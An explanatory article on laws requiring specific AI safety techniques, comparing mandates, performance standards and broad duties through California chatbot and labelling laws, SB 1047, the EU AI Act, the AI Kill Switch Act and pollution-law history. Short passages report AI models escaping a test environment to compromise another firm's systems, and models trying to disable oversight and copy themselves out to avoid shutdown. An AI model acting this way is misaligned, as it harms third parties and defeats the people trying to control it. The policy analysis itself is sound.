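# Laws that require particular AI safety techniques, and the risk of fixing immature methods in place

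## What it means for a law to prescribe a safety technique

A technique-specific mandate is a legal duty to use a named method, device or function, whatever result it achieves. For example, a building code may require sprinklers. In the 2020s, legislators in the European Union, the United States Congress and several American states began to write or propose such duties for artificial intelligence. The techniques include the ability to shut a system down, watermarks and other hidden labels in generated images, interfaces that let a person oversee a system's decisions, red-teaming (structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm), and security controls that protect a trained model from theft. Most of these methods are young. Supporters of mandates argue that waiting for better ones leaves the public unprotected. Critics fear lock-in, where a method stays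 in use after a better one exists because switching has become costly or illegal. Others would start with broad duties and make them more specific as knowledge grows.

Much of this law concerns frontier models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a chapter on how to regulate these models, defines them as general-purpose AI systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Legislators need criteria that are easier to measure. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on shutdown, covers systems only if their development took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices and a company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

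A developer trains a large AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the outputs are good enough. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, and anyone with a copy of the files that contain them can run it on suitable hardware. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a question. A developer can stop inference on its own machines but can't stop someone else from running a copy they have downloaded or stolen.

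### One aim in four legal forms

To prevent that theft, a legislature could write, "A developer shall encrypt every stored copy of its model weights." This is a technique-specific mandate, and inspectors can easily check compliance because a stored copy is either encrypted or not. But a firm could comply and still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, and it would break the law if it protected them by some better means instead of encrypting them.

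A performance standard is a legal duty to reach a stated result by whatever means the developer chooses. A standard for protecting model weights might read, "A developer shall secure its weights so that ten skilled attackers, working for six months, cannot extract them." The difficulty is then in measuring compliance, because somebody has to stage the attack, and one team's failure is only weak evidence that another team would fail.

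Under a management-based duty, the firm must plan, document and follow its own safety procedures. Such a duty might read, "A developer shall write, publish and follow a plan for protecting its weights, and shall review the plan every year." The inspector checks whether staff follow the plan. A firm that follows a weak plan therefore satisfies the duty, unless the statute also lets a regulator reject the plan.

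The last type is the broad duty, which leaves the method open, such as "A developer shall take reasonable care to prevent the theft of its models." The firm may learn what this required only afterwards, when a court or a regulator asks what a careful developer would have done. Judges often look at what other firms do, so a technique can become obligatory without any legislator having named it.

Few statutes use only one type of requirement. The text of California's second law on companion chatbots (systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user) appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law requires operators to turn off push notifications for children by default, which is a technique-specific mandate, and to document a risk assessment before release, which is a management-based one. It also requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging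 self-harm, which is close to a broad duty, and an interface whose protections children and parents can "reasonably locate, understand, and use", a result that operators may achieve with any design. Critics who call a law rigid or vague therefore need to specify the provision they mean, because the criticism seldom fits a whole act.

### Degrees of specificity

Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as two ends of a spectrum. They place "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" near the principles end, and a requirement that models "must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback" near the rules end. This training method uses people's judgments of a model's answers to shape its later behaviour. Specific rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they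 leave developers less certain and cost more to enforce. Schuett and colleagues think the best point on the spectrum can vary between requirements and change over time.

A law can be worded precisely or loosely whether it prescribes a technique or a result. A performance standard can set an exact number and leave the choice of technique open, and a mandate for a specific technique can be as loose as "use encryption".

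Real provisions fall across most of this range. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion-chatbot law, contains a rule very near the precise end. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default show a notice "at least every three hours" during a continuing conversation, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The statute specifies the use of a notice, its interval and its message, leaving the operator to decide little beyond the wording.

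The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain functions rather than particular techniques. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Its engineers could choose how to build these capabilities, at least until the Department of Homeland Security wrote the rules that the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

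A law that requires a property leaves providers more choice of method. California's SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), amends the state's AI Transparency Act, which requires providers of generative AI to put a latent disclosure in images, video and audio. This is machine-readable information in the file that identifies the AI system that made or altered it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", to the extent technically feasible. The section on disclosures gives no measure of difficulty and specifies no marking method, which fits the legislature's finding that law on a developing technology has to be "adaptive and technologically agnostic".

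One of the broader proposals, a draft from US Senate negotiators, would place a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks behind it had stalled by 29 September 2026, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

One could fairly swap the middle two, because SB 1000 is vague about durability but exact about content. The label must carry the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Precise requirements can also come from outside the statute. SB 1000 requires labels that comply or interoperate with "widely recognized industry standards", so a standards committee may settle details that the legislature left open, much as the Department would under the shutdown bill.

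### The short life of the three-hour reminder

The chatbot reminder in California's SB 243 is the most precise of these provisions, and most of its time in force has already passed. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Nothing in the statute explains why the interval is three hours. The statute also imposed two other duties towards known minors, to disclose that the user was talking to an AI and to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material.

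On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. It repeals all three duties and replaces them with a much longer list (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Operators will have to limit a child by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those settings. They will have to repeat the notice that the child is talking to an AI "periodically during extended interactions" instead of at a fixed interval. The legislature therefore made one part of the old rule vaguer and wrote new, tighter numbers for another.

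SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the repeal has no later date, but the new time limits and notices do not start until 1 July 2027. For those six months, California will apparently not require break reminders for minors, although its general duties on AI disclosure and suicide prevention will continue.

A precise number thus stayed in force for exactly one year, which is evidence against the claim that such numbers always stay in place. The evidence is slight, because the same state senator, Steve Padilla, carried both bills, and a pop-up notice costs little to build or abandon. If a method needed new hardware or a redesigned training process, firms would have far more invested in keeping the old rule.

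### The laws behind the five techniques

Several of these provisions come from the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to what a system is and what people use it for. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, and systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Among other duties, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. It was in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For general-purpose models, the duties apply to the model itself,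 whatever it is later used for. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The compliance site Agent Liability EU dates the general-purpose rules from 2 August 2025. Transparency duties can apply to both groups. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content must mark it in a machine-readable format, from 2 August 2026 for new systems and from 2 December 2026 for older ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model and screens job applicants could fall under all three sets of rules. The Act also bans some systems outright, now including those that generate intimate images of people without their consent, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes.

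The table gives one law or bill for each of the five techniques.

| Technique | Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | How specific the text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), US House | Bill, not enacted | Names four functions; leaves the engineering open |
| Watermarks and provenance labels | California AI Transparency Act, as amended by SB 1000 | In force | Lists what the label must contain; states its durability as a property |
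| Human oversight | EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Enacted; applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Requires a design that people can oversee; fixes no interface |
| Red-teaming | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Names the activity, as "adversarial testing"; fixes no protocol |
| Security controls for model weights | California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Requires a published safety plan that covers the weights; names no control |

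The shutdown row could change soon. Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. He wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, failed in September to get the unanimous consent it needed for quick passage, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

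SB 53 is the clearest management-based duty of the five, because developers write their own safety protocols. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), on the site of the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 53 as a law "requiring safety protocols" for large frontier models.

No provision in the table is as strict as the three-hour reminder, or as Schuett and colleagues' example of a rule that would prescribe one training method. The provisions mostly name a function, an activity or a property. This reduces the risk of freezing practice but does not remove it, since regulators and standards bodies can still specify the details. The wording of a Californian law can also shape practice in Europe. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's rules on marking AI content credit the Californian act with helping them to define those rules, in a statement included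 in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

### Three meanings of "works"

Saying that a safety technique works can mean three things. The first is that it performs well in tests, as encryption of stored weights does if specialists in a laboratory cannot break it. The second is that it reduces harm under the conditions in which people will use it, which is what efficacy means for the purposes of a mandate. Encryption that does well in tests can still fail to reduce harm if an employee copies the decrypted files to a laptop for convenience, because a thief can then steal them without breaking the encryption. The third is that requiring the technique improves on what firms would do anyway. If every large developer already encrypts its weights, a duty to encrypt changes little today, though it may bind a careless newcomer or stop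 a firm from dropping the practice when money is short.

How well a technique performs in tests does not settle whether it serves a law's purpose. A watermark that an expert can strip in a test may still label most of the files that ordinary users post. A technique can also work as designed while the scheme that uses it misleads people. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of that bill, includes a statement by the bill's author, Senator Becker, that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attack or even file compression. He adds that visible labels imply that unlabelled content is authentic, whether or not it is. That problem would remain even if the labels were durable.

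Each claim also needs its own evidence. Laboratory trials can show whether a technique works in tests. Finding out whether it works in use requires field data, such as incident records or observation of real users. SB 1119 partly meets this need by requiring operators to test their safety interfaces on representative samples of children and parents every two years. Judging the mandate itself requires comparing firms under the duty with similar firms outside it, or the same firms before and after. Such comparisons are rare in AI law because the field is so new, but SB 1119 may allow a rough one. It exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its independent audits until 2032, so researchers could compare operators just above that threshold with those just below.

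## The case for requiring specific measures now

Supporters of specific mandates seldom claim that the techniques are mature. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, for example, called the AI Kill Switch Act "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The argument for acting anyway is that inspectors can check for a device more easily than for safety, competing firms spend too little on protecting outsiders, some capabilities have to exist before an emergency starts, and a legal duty creates demand for better versions of the required techniques.

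### What an inspector can check

The first premise comes from American pollution law, where critics call rules that dictate how firms must cut emissions "command-and-control." Economists called these rules wasteful because they make every firm do the same thing, whatever the cost to that firm. Latin (1985), in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, defended uniform standards against proposals to "fine-tune" regulation. He objected to comparing real standards with idealized reforms. A fair comparison would be with reforms that an agency short of staff and information could carry out.

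In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), Wagner made a broader defence of technology-based standards, arguing that they are easy to issue and enforce, even-handed and adaptable, and that they give firms a moral duty to do their best when public health is at stake. To set such a standard, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first finds out what existing equipment can achieve in an industry. It does not have to work out how much harm each factory's discharge causes. AI regulators also have trouble calculating harm, since nobody can yet say with confidence how likely a given model is to cause a disaster.

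Grossman and Cole's *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?* (1999) explains why rules requiring specific measures are easier to enforce. To halve a pollutant with tradable permits, a government must find out how much each plant emits, issue permits for half the total, and then keep measuring every plant to catch cheats. It can't do this if nobody can measure emissions at the chimney. If the government instead orders every plant to install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from exhaust gas, inspectors need only check that the scrubber is there and running. Grossman and Cole quote Maloney and Yandle's description of the equipment as "itself the monitoring device".

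The United States was in roughly this position when Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. The country had 86 monitors for sulphur dioxide and one for ozone, and half of the state agencies had fewer than ten budgeted posts. Even so, the EPA later estimated that the Act's benefits exceeded its costs by about $13.7 trillion between 1970 and 1990, with a range of $4.3 trillion to $28.2 trillion. That estimate covers the entire Act, so it does not isolate the contribution of the equipment rules. Easier inspection did not guarantee compliance either. When Congress amended the Act in 1977, 200 of the country's 480 coal-fired power plants were still violating it.

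Grossman and Cole do not claim that the advantage lasts. By 1990 firms could buy affordable instruments that measured emissions continuously, and Congress set up a trading scheme for sulphur dioxide. On this reasoning, a rule requiring a particular device makes sense while measurement is poor, and a legislature should reconsider it as measurement improves.

AI seems to be in those early years, but the analogy is imperfect. In 1970, regulators could rely on a working scrubber to remove some sulphur, even where they couldn't measure how much. An inspector can confirm that a hiring system has a screen where a person can overrule it, but the screen prevents no harm if that person approves everything. Somebody has to show that an AI technique reduces harm before its presence can count as evidence of safety.

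The environmental record also supports naming a technique less strongly than it first appears to. Malloy (2010), in *The Social Construction of Regulation*, argued that a traditional rule typically bases an emission limit on a proven technology but lets firms meet it by other means. Such a rule is closer to a performance standard than to a technique-specific mandate. When a firm chooses another method, inspectors face the measuring problem again, because they can no longer just look for the usual equipment.

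### Harm that falls on outsiders

Days before Lieu introduced his bill, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Lieu said the incident showed the need for mandatory safeguards (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The incident also illustrates the second premise, since a company that had not built the models suffered at least some of the damage.

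Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which $5 million would fall on the developer. Society gains $40 million if the developer installs the safeguard, but the developer loses $5 million. A rival that skips the safeguard can also release its product sooner. If the law requires every large developer to install it, a firm that wants to be careful no longer falls behind the others by doing so.

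Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network and a supporter of the bill, comes close to denying this premise. He said that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". If that were always true, firms would build these controls without a law. His claim and the premise can both be true if customers pay for control over the systems they use themselves, such as an agent with access to their bank accounts, but pay little to protect strangers. A mandate would then make the most difference for controls that do little for the buyer.

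The premise justifies making firms take outsiders' losses into account, but does not by itself justify requiring a particular technique. Liability could also make firms consider those losses. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already holds AI developers to a standard of reasonable care, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out. Supporters of mandates can reply that courts usually act after the harm, and that no firm can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets. That reply is strongest for the rare, very large accidents that the shutdown bill addresses, and much weaker for a mislabelled image, where the harm is usually small enough for a large company to compensate.

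### Capabilities that have to exist beforehand

Lieu's argument starts from a change in what AI does: "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions." His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, spoke of "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised both men for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a shutdown requirement, though a poll can't show whether the requirement would work.

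A firm could hardly build this capability during an emergency. A widely used model runs as many copies at once, often in data centres that belong to other companies. To stop it quickly, the developer needs an up-to-date list of those copies, a way to reach each one, staff with the authority to give the order, and a plan for customers who depend on the service. The model may also interfere with the shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter, said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down.

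Governments may have to improvise too. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security direct authority to order a shutdown. But Lieu's office does not allege that Anthropic or OpenAI lacked the technical means to stop its models. The two incidents are therefore better evidence for the new legal authority than for the bill's technical mandate, which depends on the more general argument about preparation.

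That argument is stronger for some of the other techniques than for others. Weight security is at least as urgent as shutdown, because a developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model. Red-teaming can still find faults if it begins late, although people may already have been hurt by then.

Providers also need to label an image when it is generated, because they can't add a label to every copy once it has spread across the internet. The preamble to the EU AI Act justifies the Act's marking requirement on the grounds that synthetic content is increasingly hard to tell from authentic content, and it cites fraud, impersonation and misinformation as the risks. Both the Act and California's SB 1000 allow for immature methods by requiring robust marks only as far as technically feasible. This spares providers from an impossible duty, but it also lets them argue that a weak label was the best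 they could manage.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, applied the preparation argument selectively. According to Brookings, the bill would have let developers of the most expensive models design most details of their own safety protocols, subject to reasonable care, but required a shutdown capability outright. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li objected that this would kill open-source AI, because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. Legislators then clarified that the duty covered only models under the developer's control. This answered Li's objection but exempted the copies that are hardest to stop. Brookings notes that people could already remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

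### Customers for better versions

Under a mandate, inventors also know that somebody will have to buy what they make. McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, gives the example of mirex, a pesticide that the U.S. Department of Agriculture sprayed across the South to kill fire ants. Lawyers for the EPA and an environmental group argued that no market for substitutes would develop while the department supplied mirex free of charge. The parties agreed to phase it out over two years, and four companies applied to register substitutes well before the deadline. But this was a ban, which left inventors free to offer any substitute, whereas a duty to use one device creates demand for that device.

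Instruments that measure emissions continuously are a closer parallel. The first appeared in 1975, and by 1991 the U.S. government required continuous monitoring at 24 categories of industrial source. Writing in 1993, Jahnke, whom Grossman and Cole quote, linked advances in sampling, analysis and data processing to "the challenges posed by new requirements". In this case the mandate does seem to have led to better instruments, which later made a more flexible kind of law possible.

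In other environmental cases, there is clearer evidence that existing equipment spread than that new equipment was developed. Wagner thinks technology-based standards can reward pioneers, but Malloy found "little evidence" that traditional regulation had led to widespread development of new technologies. Clear rules may still help firms decide what to invest in, as the Green Economy Coalition's *Who's afraid of command and control* argues.

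If an AI law accepts any label, developers will buy the cheapest one. SB 1000 requires labels that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, which favours companies that sell the most durable labels, provided that someone tests durability.

### When a flawed measure is better than none

A technique that often fails may still be worth requiring by law. Grossman and Cole call a rule nominally efficient if its benefits exceed its costs, and relatively efficient if it does better than the alternatives. The fact that a watermark fails against experts does not show that a watermarking duty fails either test. If no better rule is available, the choice is between the flawed rule and nothing.

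Waiting for a better option can also do harm. The EPA allowed continued use of the pesticide chlordane against termites because its staff doubted that industry could quickly produce an acceptable substitute. McGarity calls this "probably a mistake", because thousands of people were exposed to chlordane in later years. But withdrawing a known hazard, as the EPA could have done, is easier to justify than requiring an unproven safeguard.

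The defence can fail when people relax other precautions because they trust the measure. Suppose the measure prevents a share *e* of the harm, and people who rely on it increase their exposure by a share *r*. The harm is then (1 − *e*)(1 + *r*) times its original level, so it increases when *r* is greater than *e*/(1 − *e*). A measure that prevents 90% of the harm still helps unless exposure grows to more than ten times its original level. One that prevents 10% increases the harm if exposure rises by more than about 11%, even without counting the cost of compliance.

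Beall's case for the shutdown bill depends on this kind of reliance. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, and he expects developers with good controls to release products faster and "deploy into higher-stakes markets". The public may get more useful AI at an acceptable risk if the controls work. But developers who trust controls that work only in drills would put unreliable systems into hospitals and power grids sooner.

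Firms can offset a safeguard's benefits even when nobody is deceived about how well it works. In 1977 Congress in effect required coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, whatever coal they burned. Many utilities that had been burning cleaner, low-sulphur coal then switched to cheaper, dirtier coal, since they had to scrub the exhaust anyway. Grossman and Cole report that national sulphur emissions may have risen as a result.

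Labels carry a particular risk because their failures are hard to see. A developer that runs a shutdown drill finds out if the model keeps running, but someone looking at a fake photograph without a label gets no warning. Senator Becker worries that people will take unlabelled content for authentic, and this risk grows as honest providers label more of their images. Encrypting stored weights poses less of this danger because the public rarely knows about it and so has little reason to change its behaviour, though a developer's own staff may still grow careless about who can open the files.

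## The case against fixing methods in law while they are immature

Critics of laws that require particular AI safety techniques argue that these methods are changing quickly and that legislators cannot tell which will last. Once a statute names a method, firms put their effort into it at the expense of others, and legislatures are slow to change the laws they pass. A law written now could therefore require a poor technique for years, even after engineers find a better one. The critics conclude that legislators should leave the choice of technique open until methods are changing less quickly.

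Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this case in a letter about SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that would have required developers to write their own safety protocols and be able to shut down their models. Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee on 23 July that best practices in AI safety were still a matter for original research. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and although the company's leaders had spent months drafting it, the first product launch under the policy exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that prescribing too much too early risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

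### How well the premises hold

The evidence of rapid change is strongest for methods of testing models. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) puts their useful life at months. Companies were using other techniques, such as encrypting files and restricting staff access to them, long before anyone trained a large language model. Anthropic's letter proposed that a developer under court order should store its weights to a high standard "consistent with best practices", which assumes that such practices exist.

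Anthropic also warned that the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024) reports that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to "premature requirements" based on underdeveloped science. Developers know more about their models than legislators do, but they also have trouble predicting what will matter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that when the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, items that turn out to matter very little tend to consume 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. If so, developers' ability to try different methods and correct mistakes easily is a better reason to leave the choice to them than their greater knowledge.

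Amodei's remark is also the most direct evidence that fixed requirements divert effort, though he gave no breakdown behind the 95%, which seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement. The diversion happened under a voluntary policy that Anthropic could rewrite, and he added that legislation is much harder to change. Requirements can divert effort only if a firm has useful safety work to neglect. A careless developer that would have done no safety work loses little when the law makes it run a mediocre test, so the diversion mainly affects firms that already take safety seriously.

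The law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart had made a similar complaint about pollution law in *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), a reply to Latin's defence of uniform standards. They argued that the "best available technology" standard, one of the technology-based standards Wagner later defended, wasted billions of dollars a year and gave firms little reason to develop anything better than the equipment regulators already knew. They preferred tradable permits, which reward a firm for every further cut in pollution. But permits work only where regulators can measure the harm, which AI regulators cannot yet do.

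The remaining premise is that mandates are slow to undo. California's three-hour chatbot reminder is a counterexample, since the requirement will have lasted exactly a year. But little depended on that rule, and economists who study lock-in have explained why methods become harder to replace as more people rely on them.

### How an inferior method can win without any law

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) used the typewriter keyboard to illustrate how a standard can become entrenched. Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. Each choice strengthened the case for the next, so QWERTY stayed in use after the mechanical problems of early typewriters had gone. David thought a better layout had lost. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), which found the evidence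 for the rival layout weak. A standard can become entrenched in this way whoever was right about keyboards, but the dispute also illustrates that people rarely have good data on a method that almost nobody adopted.

W. Brian Arthur modeled the mechanism mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because users learn from one another and suppliers build tools for it. In an example resembling one of Arthur's, method A is worth 10 to a firm, plus 1 for each earlier adopter of A, while method B is worth 8, plus 3 for each earlier adopter of B.

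| Earlier adopters of the same method | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 13 | 17 |
| 9 | 19 | 35 |

The first firm picks A because it would get 10 from A and 8 from B. The second would get 11 from A and the third 12, but each would still get only 8 from B because nobody has adopted it. Each firm makes a sensible choice for itself, and none picks B. Ten firms using A receive 145 in total, whereas ten firms using B would have received 215. Compared with what they received from A, the first firm would have received 2 less, the second the same amount, and the others more.

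A sponsor who believes in B can still break the lock-in to A by paying new firms to choose B. Once ten firms use A, an eleventh gets 20 from A or 8 from B, so the sponsor would have to pay it 12. Each firm that chooses B makes it worth 3 more to the next, so the sponsor pays the following three firms 9, 6 and 3. B is then worth as much as A to a new firm, and one more recruit puts it ahead. The sponsor spends about 30 in total.

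Suppose the law requires A and imposes a fine of 15 on each firm that uses B. The first firm recruited to B then needs a subsidy of 27 instead of 12, and the sponsor has to support nine firms instead of four, which raises the total cost from 30 to 135. If the regulator can close a firm that disobeys, no subsidy is large enough. The mandate also discourages trials of B, which matter because in practice nobody knows the payoffs in advance and people need trials to learn how good B can become.

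A legislature that had the table should require B from the beginning. The first firm would be worse off by 2, but every firm from the third onwards would be better off. Arthur's model therefore supports the case against mandates only if legislators cannot tell which method will improve most. Increasing returns also affect some safety techniques more than others. A common label for AI images becomes more useful as more software can read it, but a company can change how it encrypts its own files without waiting for anyone else.

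### How legal duties hold a method in place

Fines are only one way for a law to discourage switching. Money already spent on compliance is another. Suppose a developer has paid $20 million to install a required testing system, which costs $2 million a year to run. A newer system that works at least as well costs $15 million to install and $1 million a year to run. A newcomer with a free choice would buy the newer one, but the established developer would need 15 years of savings to recover the cost of switching. It may also lobby for the old rule, which forces new rivals to spend $20 million as well. Large companies generally find compliance easier to bear, as the law professor Mark Lemley said of SB 1047 in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*

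Some laws include a safe harbour, which protects a firm from lawsuits or penalties if it follows a listed practice. A firm that moves to a better, unlisted practice loses that protection, so its lawyers may advise against the change even when its engineers favour it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of legislative proposals, recommended that compliance with a federal AI law should not give developers a safe harbour against claims under state law. That would remove one reason to keep using a listed method, but it would also make compliance less attractive to the firms that pay for it.

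Suppliers have a motive to defend a mandate because it guarantees them customers. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the 1977 scrubber requirement partly to eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who stood to lose business if power plants could comply by burning cleaner western coal. Companies that sell watermarking software or licensed audits could gain a similar stake in an AI law.

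Even where a statute offers no safe harbour, liability can have the same effect. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, so a developer that replaced a required method with a better one could struggle to defend that decision after an accident. Anthropic's alternative to SB 1047 did not avoid this problem, because it would have made a developer share liability if its safety protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and the shortfall contributed to a catastrophe. Under such a rule, a developer can often best limit its legal risk by doing what other developers do.

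### SB 1047 and its opponents

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 version required developers to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm. A new Frontier Model Division would accredit auditors, and from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model.

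Anthropic proposed instead that each company decide what went into its safety protocol. Before a catastrophe, the state would mainly punish companies for failing to publish or follow their protocols, or for lying about them. After one, companies could be held liable. Legislators accepted many of the requested changes. They dropped the planned Division, giving some of its work to a nine-member board and an existing agency, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already knew. They also stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Brookings said this last change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

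On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It still worried that a state agency could issue binding requirements for auditors. It added that prescriptive rules could make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years.

After the amendments, the immaturity argument applied to much less of the bill. According to Kohler, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported the bill partly because it imposed no rigid design decisions or testing protocols on developers. That was a fair description, apart from the shutdown capability. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

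Most of the remaining objections concerned who would be liable and which models the bill covered. Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, argued that developers cannot foresee every use of their models, and that liability for misuse would make them defensive. She also called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and said the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Except for her criticism of the shutdown clause, these objections would apply equally to a law that named no technique.

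In his veto message, Newsom (2024) came closer to the argument about immature methods. He wrote that strategies for reducing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", and that any framework had to keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence. But his main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how dangerous their use was. Wiener replied, in a statement published by the California State Senate, that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said that without the bill, developers would face only voluntary commitments, which nobody could enforce.

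Several of these critics had money at stake. SB 1047 would have regulated Anthropic, and the flexible version it wanted resembled a policy it had already paid to write. Fortune (2024) reported that Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. A single covered model would have cost more than two-fifths of that sum, so the bill might never have applied to World Labs directly, although start-ups in general benefit when larger firms release open models to build on. Newsom had no company to protect, but he opened his message by noting that his state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the bill's requirements "premature" in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024).

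People without a model to sell shared some of the doubt. In GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI “catastrophe”*, Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said it was hard to know whether the bill would "age well with the industry". A developer's claim can be true even if the developer has a commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to look for outside evidence, especially on matters that developers are best placed to observe, such as how quickly tests of their models go out of date.

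### False assurance as a cost

Newsom feared that SB 1047 would give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models outside its scope might be just as dangerous. A law can mislead people in this way even if the techniques it requires work perfectly on the models it covers.

Immature techniques can also mislead people about the covered models. A developer may pass a required test because its model is safe or because the test measures the wrong thing, and it receives the same certificate either way. Legislators who trust the certificate may turn to other problems.

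Shortages of skilled people make misleading certificates more likely. Anthropic concedes in its 2026 framework that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", yet it would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. To limit the damage, it proposes standards for evaluators and warns against "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek out the most lenient one. A proposed federal framework has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the evaluations and audits required by that framework depended on steps the proposal had not spelled out.

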